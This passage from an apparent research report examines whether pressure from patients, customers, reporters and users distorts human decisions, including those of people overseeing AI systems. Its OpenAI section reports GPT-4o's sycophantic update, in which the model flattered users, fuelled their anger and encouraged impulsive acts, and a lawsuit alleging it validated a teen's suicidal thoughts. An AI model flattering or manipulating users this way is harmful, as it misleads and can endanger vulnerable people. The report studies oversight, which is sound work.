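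But the study covers simulated cases, and it tests diagnosis, not whether a particular patient should get a particular drug. MAI-DxO could order tests and get the results, while a patient using a chatbot may leave out an important symptom, describe it badly or ask a leading question. Patients also choose which answers to show the clinician. Suppose a clinician gives a request a 0.6 probability of being sound, and a chatbot supports 80% of sound requests but only 20% of unsound ones. The chatbot's support should raise the probability to 0.86. If patients with unsound requests keep rephrasing the question until 60% of them get a favourable answer, the same support should raise it only to 0.67, so the clinician has good reason to ask what the patient typed.

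The timing of AI advice also seems to affect clinicians. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI system's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view. A patient who begins the appointment by reading out a chatbot's diagnosis might have a similar effect, although the clinician may trust a chatbot on a patient's phone less than a tool provided for a study. In a trial of erroneous AI advice, summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI could consult ChatGPT on six imaginary cases. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct ones. The trial used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but the weakness it exposed was in the physicians' reasoning.

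Both studies concern advice that the clinician received directly. When a patient brings the advice, the clinician must also consider how the patient will take a refusal, and neither study shows how much this further affects the clinician's decision. If the hospital's software and the patient's chatbot run on the same underlying model, the clinician should not count their agreement as two independent opinions.

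### Patients in a hurry

Clinicians work under time pressure, but it is harder to show that patients cause it. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, observed prescribers on three heart wards in a London hospital. The prescribers overrode 80% of 56 alerts during ward rounds, when a team walks from bed to bed, and 51% of 63 alerts at other times. They were hurried because the team was moving on to the next patient, not because patients were rushing them.

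These overrides may not have been mistakes. Most of the difference came from reminders to assess a patient's risk of blood clots, which prescribers overrode 93% of the time on rounds and 32% of the time otherwise. Staff usually did those assessments in the afternoon, so many prescribers were postponing the assessment when they overrode the reminder. The study observed only 18 people and did not judge whether the overrides were appropriate.

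A survey that Sirota and colleagues cite gives more direct, though cruder, evidence. In 2014, 44% of the family doctors surveyed admitted they had prescribed antibiotics to get a patient to leave the consulting room, and 45% had prescribed them for a viral infection knowing that they wouldn't work. In the first case, the patient stayed in the room rather than demanding a quick decision, and a prescription was the fastest way to end the appointment. This is the case in the earlier model where delay and refusal both carry a penalty and approval removes both. The survey doesn't show how often any one doctor did this, and doctors may remember the worst appointments best.

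### Varying the request and the recommendation together

The antidepressant experiment varied the patient's request but involved no AI system. *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment* (Ryan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI output affected the decisions of 420 primary care physicians, who received a written case, an AI tool for prescribing or referral, and the tool's recommendation. To show whether patients' requests influence clinicians who oversee AI, a study would need to include both a patient's request and an AI recommendation.

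An experiment could independently vary whether the patient asks for the drug, whether the AI system recommends it, and whether it is appropriate for the patient, which makes eight versions of a case. Each clinician would see one version, decide whether to approve the drug, and estimate the probability that it is appropriate. The researchers would also record how long each clinician spent checking the case.

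If a patient's request raised approvals by the same amount whatever the AI system recommended, the older findings on doctors would apply fairly directly to AI oversight. If it had less effect when the system advised against the drug, the recommendation would be making it somewhat easier for clinicians to refuse, as a fixed rule does. It would be worrying if requests had a large effect when the system wrongly recommended the drug, especially if clinicians also spent less time checking. The request and the recommendation would then both favour approval, and the human check would fail where the organisation needed it most.

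Detecting such combinations would take nearly 800 clinicians, assuming that about half of them approve on average and that the AI system's advice changes the effect of the patient's request by 20 percentage points. Detecting a 20-point effect of the request itself would take roughly 200. Both figures are for an 80% chance of detection. Another group of clinicians could get the AI system's advice in identical words from the patient's phone instead of the hospital's software, which would show whether clinicians discount the advice because the patient brought it.

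Written cases would make these numbers affordable. But the Tuscan doctors said requests made them less willing to agree, while the American doctors did what an actor in the room asked. At least some of the appointments should therefore use actors whom the clinicians believe to be real patients.

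## Do angry customers get more from the staff who handle escalations?

When a company has an AI system answer customers first, the system settles the routine cases and passes on those it can't settle or isn't allowed to. The staff who handle these escalations therefore deal mostly with people whom the system has already refused, misunderstood or made to repeat themselves.

Suppose 1,000 customers contact the shop and 100 of them are angry. The system settles the cases of 780 calm customers and 20 angry ones, which leaves 120 calm and 80 angry customers for the staff. Four in ten of the customers the staff deal with are now angry, compared with one in ten of all customers, although nobody has become angrier. The remaining requests are also harder to judge. The system has already paid the obvious refunds, so more of the staff's cases are close calls, where a little pressure can decide the outcome.

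### Getting past the machine

Dealing with a chatbot probably makes customers somewhat angrier. The advisory firm Gartner surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026. *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human* (Davison, 2026) reports that half of them said generative AI made dealing with companies easier, but 87% thought it essential that companies using it offer a way to reach a person, as some laws now require. A Gartner analyst added that after several failed attempts with an AI tool, customers are less likely to use it again.

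Some customers try to force a transfer to a human. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a poll of 1,001 US adults commissioned by Parloa, which sells AI service agents. More than half admitted trying to get round a chatbot. Of those, 43.9% had shouted "human" or "person" down the phone, and 17% reported swearing.

Both surveys come from firms with something to sell, and both rely on what customers say about themselves. Neither tracked how the customers treated the employee who eventually answered. Someone who swears at a machine may be polite to a person, if only out of relief, but a customer whose swearing led to a transfer has just learned that swearing can get results.

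### Four studies of anger and compensation

In *When and Why a Squeakier Wheel Gets More Grease*, Glikson, Rees and colleagues (2019) ran four studies, none involving AI, to test whether angrier customers get more money. The researchers expected the answer to depend on power distance, which is how much a person accepts hierarchy and unequal power. People high in power distance are more likely to think, for example, that employees should not disagree with management decisions.

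The first study measured only how angry customers get. Fifty people with at least a year's experience in customer service recalled the last time a customer was angry with them and rated that anger at 4.4 out of 5 on average. Memory may have inflated the figure, since they gave higher ratings to incidents from months or years ago (4.85) than to recent ones (3.92).

In the second study, 157 business students played a bank employee. They were in Israel, where power distance is low, and Singapore, where it is high. A client had complained about a commission of 1.3% per quarter and wanted compensation. Some students read a message from a client who was "really angry" but said please. Others read almost the same words with exclamation marks, a "How dare you!" and a demand for immediate compensation. The client's investments and the grounds for the complaint were the same in both versions. The students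 also saw a list of recent payments to other unhappy customers, which ranged from $200 to $1,200.

In the third study, 131 MBA students in the United States did the same task. This time the researchers measured each student's power distance with a questionnaire more than a week beforehand, instead of inferring it from the student's country.

| Average compensation | Less angry message | Angrier message |
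|---|---|---|
| Students in Israel (low power distance) | $132 | $259 |
| Students in Singapore (high power distance) | $218 | $76 |
| US students low in power distance | $67 | $129 |
| US students high in power distance | $166 | $87 |

Extra anger roughly doubled what people low in power distance paid and cut what people high in it paid by at least half. The US students' ratings of the client help explain why. Those low in power distance paid more when they saw the client as a threat, including as someone likely to damage the company's reputation or tell others about the complaint, while those high in it paid less when they found the client rude and disrespectful.

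The students don't seem to have treated anger as evidence. Those who read the angrier message and those who didn't thought the client had suffered about the same amount of damage, and controlling for their views on damage didn't change the results. In the model's terms, anger changed s but not p, much as high expectations did in the ear-infection experiment with British doctors. For the students who took offence, s may have become negative, because refusing a rude client is mildly satisfying. If L = 9 and G = 1, an s of −0.5 raises the approval threshold from 0.9 to 0.95. Taking offence, like suspicion, is a possible reason why intense pressure sometimes backfires with auditors.

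The studies compared an angrier message with a less angry one and did not test a calm message. Glikson and colleagues cite negotiation research by Adam and Brett, in which people conceded more to mild or moderate anger than to no anger or intense anger. Customers who want compensation might therefore get the most by showing mild or moderate anger.

### When customers can't harm the staff

In the fourth study, which bears directly on shielding, Glikson and colleagues recruited people online who had service experience and described a customer who wanted compensation for a $30 overdraft fee. Before deciding, participants read a notice saying that the firm's customers could not harm service staff and that the staff did not feel threatened. The 65 people in the final sample offered an average of $27.72 after the less angry message and $20.62 after the angrier one. Nearly all of them were low in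 power distance, and in the earlier studies such people had paid the angrier client more.

The notice describes a protection that, like dropping ratings from performance reviews, removes only customers' power to punish employees. If angry customers get more money mainly because employees feel threatened, this protection should end that advantage while leaving employees with the same information about the case.

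But the study can't show that the notice reversed the effect, because every participant read it. Its results can only be compared with those of the earlier studies, which used different people, a different complaint and much larger sums. The ratings also give some reason for doubt. Participants agreed that the customer was "threatening" about as strongly as the US students had (3.50 out of 5, against 3.44), although they thought it less likely that the customer would tell others (3.14 against 3.99). Telling people that staff "do not feel threatened" may also have hinted at how they should answer.

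The sample was also small. The researchers excluded 13 of about 78 otherwise eligible people, mostly for ignoring instructions or answering inconsistently. The rest read a scenario with no money or job at stake. A better study would randomly show the notice to half the participants. If payments varied as much as they did here, it would need about 400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that the notice changed the effect of anger by $7.

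Even at face value, the result only partly supports shielding. Both customers had overdrawn by $31.76 because a holiday delayed their pay, so they had equally good claims. The less angry one got back nearly the whole fee and the angrier one about two thirds. Employees who stop fearing customers may start to punish them for rudeness, which is partly excusable in someone who has just spent an hour arguing with a chatbot.

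### Aggression and mistakes

Anger can also make employees worse at their work. Rafaeli, Erez and colleagues tested this in four experiments, published as *When customers exhibit verbal aggression, employees pay cognitive costs* (2012). In the first, participants remembered less of what customers had asked for when the customers were aggressive. In the second, aggression impaired recognition memory and working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) among employees of a mobile phone company. In the third, aggression did less harm to people who could take another person's point of view. In the fourth, aggression lowered the quality of participants' work, especially when it came from high-status customers.

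According to the University of Maryland's *Eliminating Service Errors from Hostile Customer Encounters* (2012), students in Israel and England handled simulated customer requests, and those who met several aggressive customers in a row did much worse. Employees who handle only escalations are more likely to meet several aggressive customers in a row than those who take every call. The experiments didn't involve AI, but the effect probably carries over to people who oversee AI systems, because they also have to remember what a customer said while checking it against a file.

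User pressure can therefore weaken an overseer's grasp of the facts as well as their intention to decide properly, which may hurt the customer who applies it. In the earlier refund example, the request succeeded only because the customer sent a document as well as applying pressure. If the employee is too rattled to take in the document, the customer gets nothing. A similar lapse may help another customer with a bad claim, if the employee forgets a detail that should have led to a refusal.

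Evidence from real conversations is weaker but covers far more people. *Cognitive and Emotional Load Influence Response Time of Service Agents* (Rafaeli, Altman and Yom-Tov, 2019) analysed 145,995 text chats between customers and the 53 service agents of a large transport company. The agents took 75 seconds on average to answer a message, and longer when customers were more negative. Angry customers might have harder problems, so the researchers also looked at changes within 48,837 longer conversations. After a customer's messages became more negative, the agent's next two replies came about half a second later for a typical increase in negativity. Slow replies did not make customers more negative.

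Half a second is a small delay, though the true effect is probably larger, because the software recognised only 24% of the cases in which customers expressed negative emotion. The researchers could not read the chats, so they don't know whether the slower replies were worse or more careful. Long messages also slowed the agents down. Across whole conversations, a typical increase in the number of words a customer wrote added five to six seconds to each reply, or about 29 seconds over an average chat.

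### Breaking the rules for a customer

Employees sometimes bend a company's rules because they think the customer deserves it. Kim and Zhan (2023), in *Should You Let Employees Break the Rules to Make Customers Happy?*, argue that this is often good for everyone. Customers become more satisfied and loyal, partly out of gratitude, and employees enjoy their work more because they can use their own judgement and build relationships. Kim and Zhan recommend that companies make their rules flexible and consult frontline staff when revising procedures.

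Employees sometimes have good reason to override an AI system when a customer complains. A system that refuses every refund after 30 days will refuse a customer who spent those 30 days in hospital. An employee who grants that refund is doing an overseer's job, even if the payment breaks the written policy. If a company treated every such override as a failure to resist pressure, it would train its staff to agree with the system.

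However, a customer who merely shouted might get the same payment. In the model, an exception is right if p is high enough to justify it without counting s. Friendliness can also distort the decision. One rough test is whether the employee would have made the same exception for a stranger who wrote a short letter and could never find out who decided.

Customer satisfaction doesn't show which exceptions were justified, since a customer who gets an undeserved refund is also likely to be pleased. Kim and Zhan advise against breaking rules where safety or fairness is critical, and say that managers should support employees under pressure from entitled customers. The fairness condition rules out many exceptions, because other customers with the same excuse may never reach a sympathetic employee. If the shop recorded the reasons for exceptions, it could notice which ones recur and change the rule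 for everybody, including those who accepted the first refusal.

Those records need some care if the company also uses them to train its AI system, because the system could learn from past overrides to pay the kinds of customers who frightened the staff.

### Complaints that AI tools write

Writing an effective complaint used to take time, confidence and decent prose, but many customers now have a tool that can draft the text in minutes. In the Gartner survey, customers were about three times as likely to have used an outside tool such as ChatGPT for their latest service problem as to have used the company's own chatbot.

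The best evidence on this question comes from complaints about financial firms to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US government agency. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) ran detection software on 1,134,512 complaints from March 2015 to March 2024. The share very probably written with AI rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 9.8% in March 2024. Firms gave some form of relief, not always money, for 49.3% of these complaints, compared with 39.9% of those apparently written without AI.

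People who use AI may differ from people who don't, so the researchers used two features of the complainant's neighbourhood that should affect AI use but not the merits of a complaint: internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. Both predicted AI use, and neither had predicted relief before ChatGPT existed. The researchers estimate that using AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of two points. The estimate could be wrong if something else about these neighbourhoods began to affect relief after 2022.

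Shin and colleagues also ran three experiments in which 1,010 people in the US imagined handling complaints. The facts stayed the same, but AI had edited some versions to be clearer, more coherent and more professional. Participants were more likely to grant relief for the edited versions, so good presentation seems to win money by itself. That need not be a mistake, since a handler may miss a sound claim in a muddled letter and find it in a clear one. But a professional letter may also suggest that the customer knows how to sue, which raises s. We can't tell which version got the right answer just from knowing that the facts were the same.

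AI help may reduce one unfairness in user pressure, which is that some customers are poorly placed to argue with an employee on the phone. AI users seem to have been people who would otherwise have been less likely to get relief, and early use was most common in areas where more residents speak another language at home. But the findings on anger suggest that AI could also make pressure more effective. Glikson's participants paid more when they felt threatened and less when they found the customer rude, and a chatbot can easily write a letter that is both threatening and polite. No one in those studies read such a letter, so this is a guess.

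### Longer letters for the people who answer them

Most of the evidence on volume comes from public bodies. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collected 84 cases from 11 countries in which officials or reputable outside sources linked a surge in requests or complaints to AI. Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%, and half the cases showed both changes. Some letters to German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, were more than 4,000 pages long.

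Schmitz and colleagues describe the strain so far as moderate. They don't claim that AI caused the surges, some of which began before ChatGPT. They included only cases where somebody had blamed AI, so their collection can't show how common the problem is. The same caution applies to the rise in complaints to the UK's Housing Ombudsman, from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025 (Сизов, 2026, *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами*).

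The reports from staff are fairly consistent, however. In 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Guardian, a senior caseworker for a British member of parliament estimates that about half of the office's emails involve AI and says that these take longer to handle. In the same article, an association of local government lawyers reports that most complaints have grown to as much as ten times their former length, with the longest known one running to about 200 pages. Some letters cite foreign cases that have no force in Britain, but staff still have to check whether they contain a real grievance. New Zealand's Office of the Ombudsman, in *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information* (2026), likewise says that some apparently AI-written complaints lack focus and take investigators longer.

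Longer complaints also affect people who didn't use AI to write theirs. A reviewer who works 30 hours a week can spend half an hour on each of 60 complaints. If 30 of them are long enough to need an hour, all 60 take 45 hours. The reviewer must let a backlog grow or spend a third less time on every case, including those of people who wrote half a page.

A long complaint may also make refusal more of a nuisance, even if the customer doesn't intend it. Paying a $30 refund takes a minute, but refusing it properly might mean answering every point in a 40-page letter. That would raise s and give the reviewer a reason to pay. None of these reports measures whether reviewers give in more often, and Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that the people filing more claims in the German social courts had become more likely to win.

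AI agents could also pursue complaints after the first refusal by chasing replies, making follow-up calls and meeting deadlines. Schmitz and colleagues list these as possible uses but found almost no sign of them yet. In nearly all their cases, AI wrote the text and a person did the rest. If automatic follow-up becomes common, persistence will no longer depend on how much free time a customer has, but it will also be weaker evidence that a claim is sound. Suppose 60% of customers with sound claims write a third time, and only 20% of those with unsound claims do. A third letter then triples the odds that a claim is sound, but it should no longer affect those odds once software writes one for every customer.

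The tools are also more persuasive than most customers. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is only indirect evidence about overseers. The effect on an employee deciding on a refund could be much smaller because the employee, unlike a donor, has rules to follow and an order history to check.

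## Do reports and campaigns change what moderators and AI companies decide?

Most people who want a social media post removed press a report button and never speak to the person who decides. Software largely determines what happens next.

Automated systems check each post on Facebook and Instagram as it goes up. Meta, which owns both, says these systems remove most rule-breaking content before anyone reports it and pass unclear cases to human reviewers. User reports enter the same process. Software settles some of them alone, and the rest wait in a queue that Meta orders by how much harm the content could do, how quickly people are sharing it and how likely it is to break the rules. The number of reports is not one of these factors, though it could affect the estimate of how likely the content is to break the rules. Instagram tells users that the number of reports doesn't determine whether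 it removes something.

Meta's reviewers once spent most of their time on reported posts, many of them harmless, until the company moved them towards the content its software ranked as most dangerous. It partly reversed this change in January 2025. According to *Bystanders and Reporters* by Quint et al. (2026), Meta said it would rely more on someone reporting a problem before it acts on less serious violations. Posts with such violations may now go unreviewed unless someone reports them.

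People who report content differ from the general public. Quint's team surveyed 699 people who had sent reports to REspect!, a German organisation whose reports platforms must prioritise, and 1,353 members of the general population. The reporters were older, better educated, more politically active and further to the left, and they cared more about protecting people from harmful speech. Only about 5% of Germans report through outside organisations, so people who report directly to a platform may differ from those in the survey. Still, a moderator who used reports to gauge public opinion would probably misjudge what the public wants.

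Sending more reports doesn't guarantee a human review. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, describes one such case in *Image of gender based violence* (2024). A user several times reported a photograph of a Syrian activist who had been physically attacked, but no human moderator reviewed it. Users also reported a video of a captive held by Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group. According to Global Freedom of Expression's *Sudans Rapid Support Forces Video Captive* (2024), Meta didn't prioritise those reports and closed one user's appeal unread. It removed the video only after the Board asked about it.

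In another case, two reports led Meta to take down a news page with about 90,000 followers. According to the Oversight Board's *Reporting on Somaliland Current Affairs* (2025), a single reviewer removed the page for hateful conduct, along with four posts that nobody had reported. Neither the page nor the posts broke any rule. Meta couldn't explain the original decisions, so we can't tell whether the reports led the reviewer to expect a violation or only brought the page to the attention of someone careless. The Board chooses which cases to hear, so these examples show what can happen, but not how often.

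### What Reddit moderators see

Volunteers run each of Reddit's communities, called subreddits. Their moderation queue lists posts and comments that users have reported or that filters have caught. One of these filters, AutoModerator, applies rules the moderators write. A moderator who releases a post that AutoModerator wrongly held back is overriding an automated system. Reddit moderation is therefore closer to AI oversight than the settings in most of the medical evidence are, although AutoModerator only matches fixed patterns.

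Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 moderators who together moderate 408 subreddits. About half of those who used the moderation queue worked straight through it at least some of the time, and a few started with the oldest items because that seemed fairer. Others chose what to read first. Some put reports from humans ahead of automated ones because they thought human reports were more likely to reflect a real problem, while others began with filtered posts so that innocent ones wouldn't have to wait.

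Reports also affected what some moderators expected to find. One compared them to smoke alarms and advised new moderators to look for clusters, since these probably mean a bigger problem. A few dealt with contentious posts early to head off more reports or complaints. This anticipated pressure affected when they looked at a post, but not necessarily what they decided. More than 84% of moderators at least sometimes left the queue to look for context, such as the rest of the conversation or the author's history, and 58% consulted other moderators.

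The survey records what moderators say they do. It didn't compare their decisions on posts with many reports to those on posts with few, and no study appears to have isolated the effect of the report count on the final decision. Since heavily reported posts are probably worse on average, researchers would have to show moderators the same posts in the same order and vary only the count to measure this effect.

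A report can change whether a comment is removed without changing anyone's judgement, because it can get a moderator to look at a comment they would otherwise have missed. *Modeling the Modqueue* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2024) cites research which found that Reddit moderators remove only about one in ten antisocial comments. If moderators saw one in eight of these comments and removed 80% of those they saw, a report that guaranteed a look would raise a comment's chance of removal from 10% to 80%, even if the moderator ignored the report when deciding.

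The closest causal evidence comes from Wikipedia, where software flags edits that look damaging. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (2020) estimates that flagging made moderators more likely to undo an edit, especially one by an established editor, whose work they might otherwise have trusted. Flagging also made others less likely to reverse the moderator's decision, which suggests that the flags mostly drew attention to real problems. But users could not organize to add more flags, because software generated them, so the study does not test the effect of campaigns.

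### Mass reporting

In mass reporting, many users report the same target together, or a few people do so through many accounts. For *The weaponization of platform governance*, Meisner (2023) interviewed social media creators who had been mass-reported, sometimes with automated tools, by attackers trying to get their posts removed or accounts banned. All the interviewees had been targets, so the interviews describe the harm but can't be used to estimate how often such campaigns succeed.

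A moderator who treats coordinated reports as independent will overestimate the chance that a post breaks the rules. Suppose that chance is 0.2 before anyone reports the post, and that each independent report is twice as likely if the post breaks the rules as if it doesn't. Three independent reports multiply the odds by eight, which raises the probability to 0.67. If all three came from one group chat, they deserve about as much weight as a single report, and the probability is only 0.33.

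Reddit's moderators often can't tell which situation they are in. In a survey by Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, some moderators wanted Reddit to group related reports or give moderators information about the people who sent them. Platforms can suspend people who keep sending unfounded reports, but each person in a large campaign may need to send only one.

A successful campaign might also affect posts it didn't target. Meta uses its reviewers' decisions to train its software, so if false reports persuade a reviewer to remove an acceptable post, the software may learn to remove similar posts.

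### Harassment of volunteer moderators

False reports waste moderators' time even when moderators reject them all. Tabassum, Mackey and colleagues (2024) analysed 115 discussions from two Reddit forums where moderators ask for help, in *Investigating Moderation Challenges to Combating Hate and Harassment*. Moderators described people who filled their queues with false reports, or used the text box on the report form to send threats and slurs. One user sent the same abusive message 30 times within a minute. One moderator described a stalker who followed them around the site and posted personal details about them.

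Some users threatened consequences outside Reddit. After a user posted a bad review of a doctor on a subreddit, someone claiming to be the doctor's lawyer threatened to sue the moderators, and one moderator had to find a lawyer. Deleting the review would have been much easier for an unpaid volunteer. In the model, s was large and the moderators had no employer to bear any of it.

Users can also turn Reddit's enforcement against moderators, since several false reports can get a moderator's account suspended across the whole site. One moderator wrote that Reddit had banned a colleague for reporting misuse of the report button, and that they were now nervous about doing the same. This is some of the most direct evidence that pressure changes what moderators do, although it concerns a decision to report someone rather than a decision about a post. As with customer ratings, users had power because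 of how the organisation responded to them.

Moderators mostly post in these forums when they are stuck, so the discussions overrepresent difficult cases. Tabassum and colleagues don't say how common such harassment is or whether it makes moderators more lenient.

Reddit has reduced some of this pressure. Moderators can ignore further reports on an item, so they don't have to keep seeing the same complaint. Reddit also limits how fast anyone, including moderators, can send reports, so during a surge of false reports a team may have to divide the reporting of culprits among several people.

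### Who sets the pace of paid moderation?

Large platforms often outsource moderation, and the workers have little time for each decision. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) describes a study of moderators in India by Tania Chatterjee, who interviewed them and watched some of their work through screen-sharing. The moderators typically had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, or 15 to 20 seconds for each. They tended to pick the items they could settle fastest and leave the complicated ones. They also relied on tools that remove flagged words or phrases, because this was quicker than assessing the items themselves.

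Users create some of this work by posting and reporting, but employers set the number of items a moderator must review each shift. If a campaign adds 3,000 reports to the queue, a moderator with a target of 1,500 items still has about 19 seconds for each, and the backlog grows by two shifts. The moderator has less time per item only if a manager raises the target. A volunteer with a longer queue must either spend less time on each report or work longer.

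Keeping users away from the Indian moderators would therefore do little to relieve the moderators' time pressure. Their working conditions may even help a user get a reported post removed without pressuring anybody. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it.

### Extra review for prominent users

The Oversight Board's *Meta’s cross-check program*, an opinion published in December 2022, explains that Meta normally removed a post as soon as it identified a violation, but if the author was on a cross-check list, the post stayed up until more people had reviewed it. The lists included business partners and government leaders. In late 2021 Meta added a second branch of the programme, which selected posts for extra review based on their content instead of their author.

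The programme addressed a real problem. At the time, Meta was trying to enforce its content rules about 100 million times a day. Even with 99% accuracy, it would make a million mistakes a day, and more careful review could prevent some of them.

But the extra review took more than five days on average, partly because Meta had selected more posts than its reviewers could handle. Meanwhile, posts that Meta had already identified as violations could spread. Listed users were also more likely to reach reviewers who could consider context and apply exceptions, so their posts were probably more likely to stay up. The Board concluded that Meta had chosen whom to protect largely based on its business interests. It criticised Meta for keeping the lists secret and for failing to show that it tracked whether cross-check made decisions more accurate.

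Meta seems to have used cross-check because it anticipated trouble; the evidence doesn't show that a celebrity or advertiser pressed a particular reviewer. Wrongly removing a famous person's post can bring bad publicity or lose business, while an ordinary user can do little about a wrongful removal, so Meta took more care with famous people's posts. Under cross-check, users' power affected how many reviewers saw a post and what exceptions those reviewers could make.

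Cross-check can also protect people whose opponents might organise a campaign against them. Meta says cross-check reduces the amount of content taken down because of false reports. This is a good reason to give some accounts extra review, but not to choose them for their commercial value.

The Board made 32 recommendations. One was to shield the people who decide cases involving human rights or the public interest by not having them report to teams that manage relations with governments or affected users. Meta agreed only in part, and its public policy staff continued to advise on difficult cases. Meta rejected five recommendations outright, including publicly labeling some listed accounts and telling people who report those accounts that special procedures apply. It argued that revealing who was on the lists would attract attackers and encourage people to exploit the system.

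Meta agreed to clear the backlog, to separate business partners from people listed on human rights grounds where possible, and to keep removing extremely serious violations before the extra review ends. In April 2024 it also renamed the branch based on lists of users. These were mostly commitments, so it is unclear how long listed users' posts now stay up.

The programme still existed in October 2025, when the Board decided the Somaliland case, and follower count was still one criterion for inclusion. The Somaliland news page was not on the list. The other branch should have caught the mistake, but didn't. When the page's administrator appealed about the four posts, six reviewers took part, including the one who had made the original decisions, and Meta upheld every decision. It blamed the errors on tired reviewers and on software that completed some reviews automatically when a moderator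 stepped away. Nobody reviewed the appeal about the page itself.

In January 2026, Meta promised in *Reporting on Somaliland Current Affairs Bundle* (2025) to include more journalists on its lists. It also said it would aim to send more pages, profiles and groups accused of severe violations to specialists before acting. It was still considering whether to bar reviewers in all its appeal queues from hearing appeals against their own decisions, a change it feared might cause delays and technical errors.

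### Users who press an AI developer

Staff at an AI company oversee a model when they decide whether to release, change or withdraw it. The clearest case of users influencing such a decision involves GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in May 2024. The evidence is directly about AI, but most of it comes from OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, who had an interest in appearing responsive to customers.

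On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

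Users' approval also influenced the people who decided to release the update. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. The company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' concerns, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

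The favourable ratings made it harder for OpenAI to justify holding the update back because of a few testers' impressions, although nobody had threatened the company or asked for a more flattering model. User feedback after the release then helped OpenAI recognise the problem. Users can explain in a complaint what is wrong with a model, whereas a thumbs-up shows only that they liked an answer.

Users applied pressure more deliberately in August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT with almost no warning. Many users protested, and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. They could also question Altman and his colleagues directly on Reddit on 8 August. Altman announced that paying subscribers would be able to use GPT-4o again, and within a week it was back in the menu for all of them. He wrote that suddenly removing models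 people depended on had been a mistake.

The restored model was not the version that OpenAI had withdrawn in April, but there were still reasons to worry about it. On tests designed to provoke sycophancy, OpenAI found that GPT-5 had cut the rate of sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6%, yet the company brought the older model back within days. It is hard to see what OpenAI could have learned about the model's safety in that time. The people most attached to GPT-4o were probably among the most likely to protest, and some of them may have been the people its agreeableness could harm most. Later that month, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had validated his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility.

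On the other reading, OpenAI learned something it needed to know from the protests. Some people had built their work around GPT-4o, and others relied on it for company or emotional support, so taking it away overnight could hurt them even if GPT-5 was the better model. OpenAI's tests of how the models behaved couldn't show how people would react to losing one.

The model of approval thresholds shows why OpenAI's decision alone can't reveal whether users informed the company or pressured it. If wrongly restoring GPT-4o would cause a loss of 6 and wrongly refusing to restore it a loss of 2, OpenAI should restore it only if the request has more than a 0.75 probability of being sound. The threshold falls to 0.5 if users show that the loss from a wrongful refusal is really 6. It also falls to 0.5 if users reveal nothing but their threats add a loss of 2 to any refusal, whether or not the request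 is sound.

The terms on which OpenAI brought back GPT-4o suggest that pressure played a part. Only paying users got the model back, although an abrupt removal could hurt free users too. OpenAI may have had other reasons for this limit, such as the expense of running another model for everyone. It also set no end date at first. The protests were a good reason to delay the removal but a much weaker one to keep the model indefinitely, since concern about abruptness would have justified a transition period with a clear deadline.

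OpenAI didn't give way on everything. In September 2025 it began sending some sensitive conversations to a different model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o, and many subscribers objected. On 29 January 2026 it announced, this time with two weeks' notice, that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it went ahead despite further protests. OpenAI said in the announcement that feedback about GPT-4o's warmth had shaped its newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates demand, because most ChatGPT users didn't pay and so couldn't choose it.

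## Does separating decision makers from those who press them improve decisions?

Shielding overseers from users may not improve decisions, even if pressure distorts them, because it may also deprive overseers of what users know. A trial could test this by shielding some overseers of an AI system and not others, but no such trial appears to have been published. The nearest AI experiment is *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), in which another person watched over a video call how participants used AI recommendations to label images. The labels didn't affect the person watching, so the experiment concerns being observed rather than being pressed.

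The best available evidence comes from studies of referees, auditors, immigration judges and benefit claim assessors, none of whom is described as overseeing an AI system.

### Referees in empty stadiums

Football referees decide how much time to add at the end of a match to make up for stoppages. In 2005 Luis Garicano, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Canice Prendergast reported that referees in two seasons of Spanish football added more time when the home team was one goal behind than when it was one goal ahead. The bias was larger when attendance was higher, so the researchers attributed it to pressure from the home crowd. But clubs with big crowds also tend to be richer and more famous, which could sway a referee in other ways.

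The pandemic provided a better test, because most football leagues stopped in March 2020 and resumed some weeks later in empty stadiums with the same teams and referees. *Causal effects of an absent crowd on performances and refereeing decisions* (Bryson, Dolton and colleagues, 2021) compared 1,498 matches without spectators with about 5,000 others from the same season, across 17 countries. Referees normally show more yellow cards to the away team. Without a crowd, they showed away teams 0.22 fewer cards per match and home teams about 0.10 more, so the gap shifted by roughly a third of a card.

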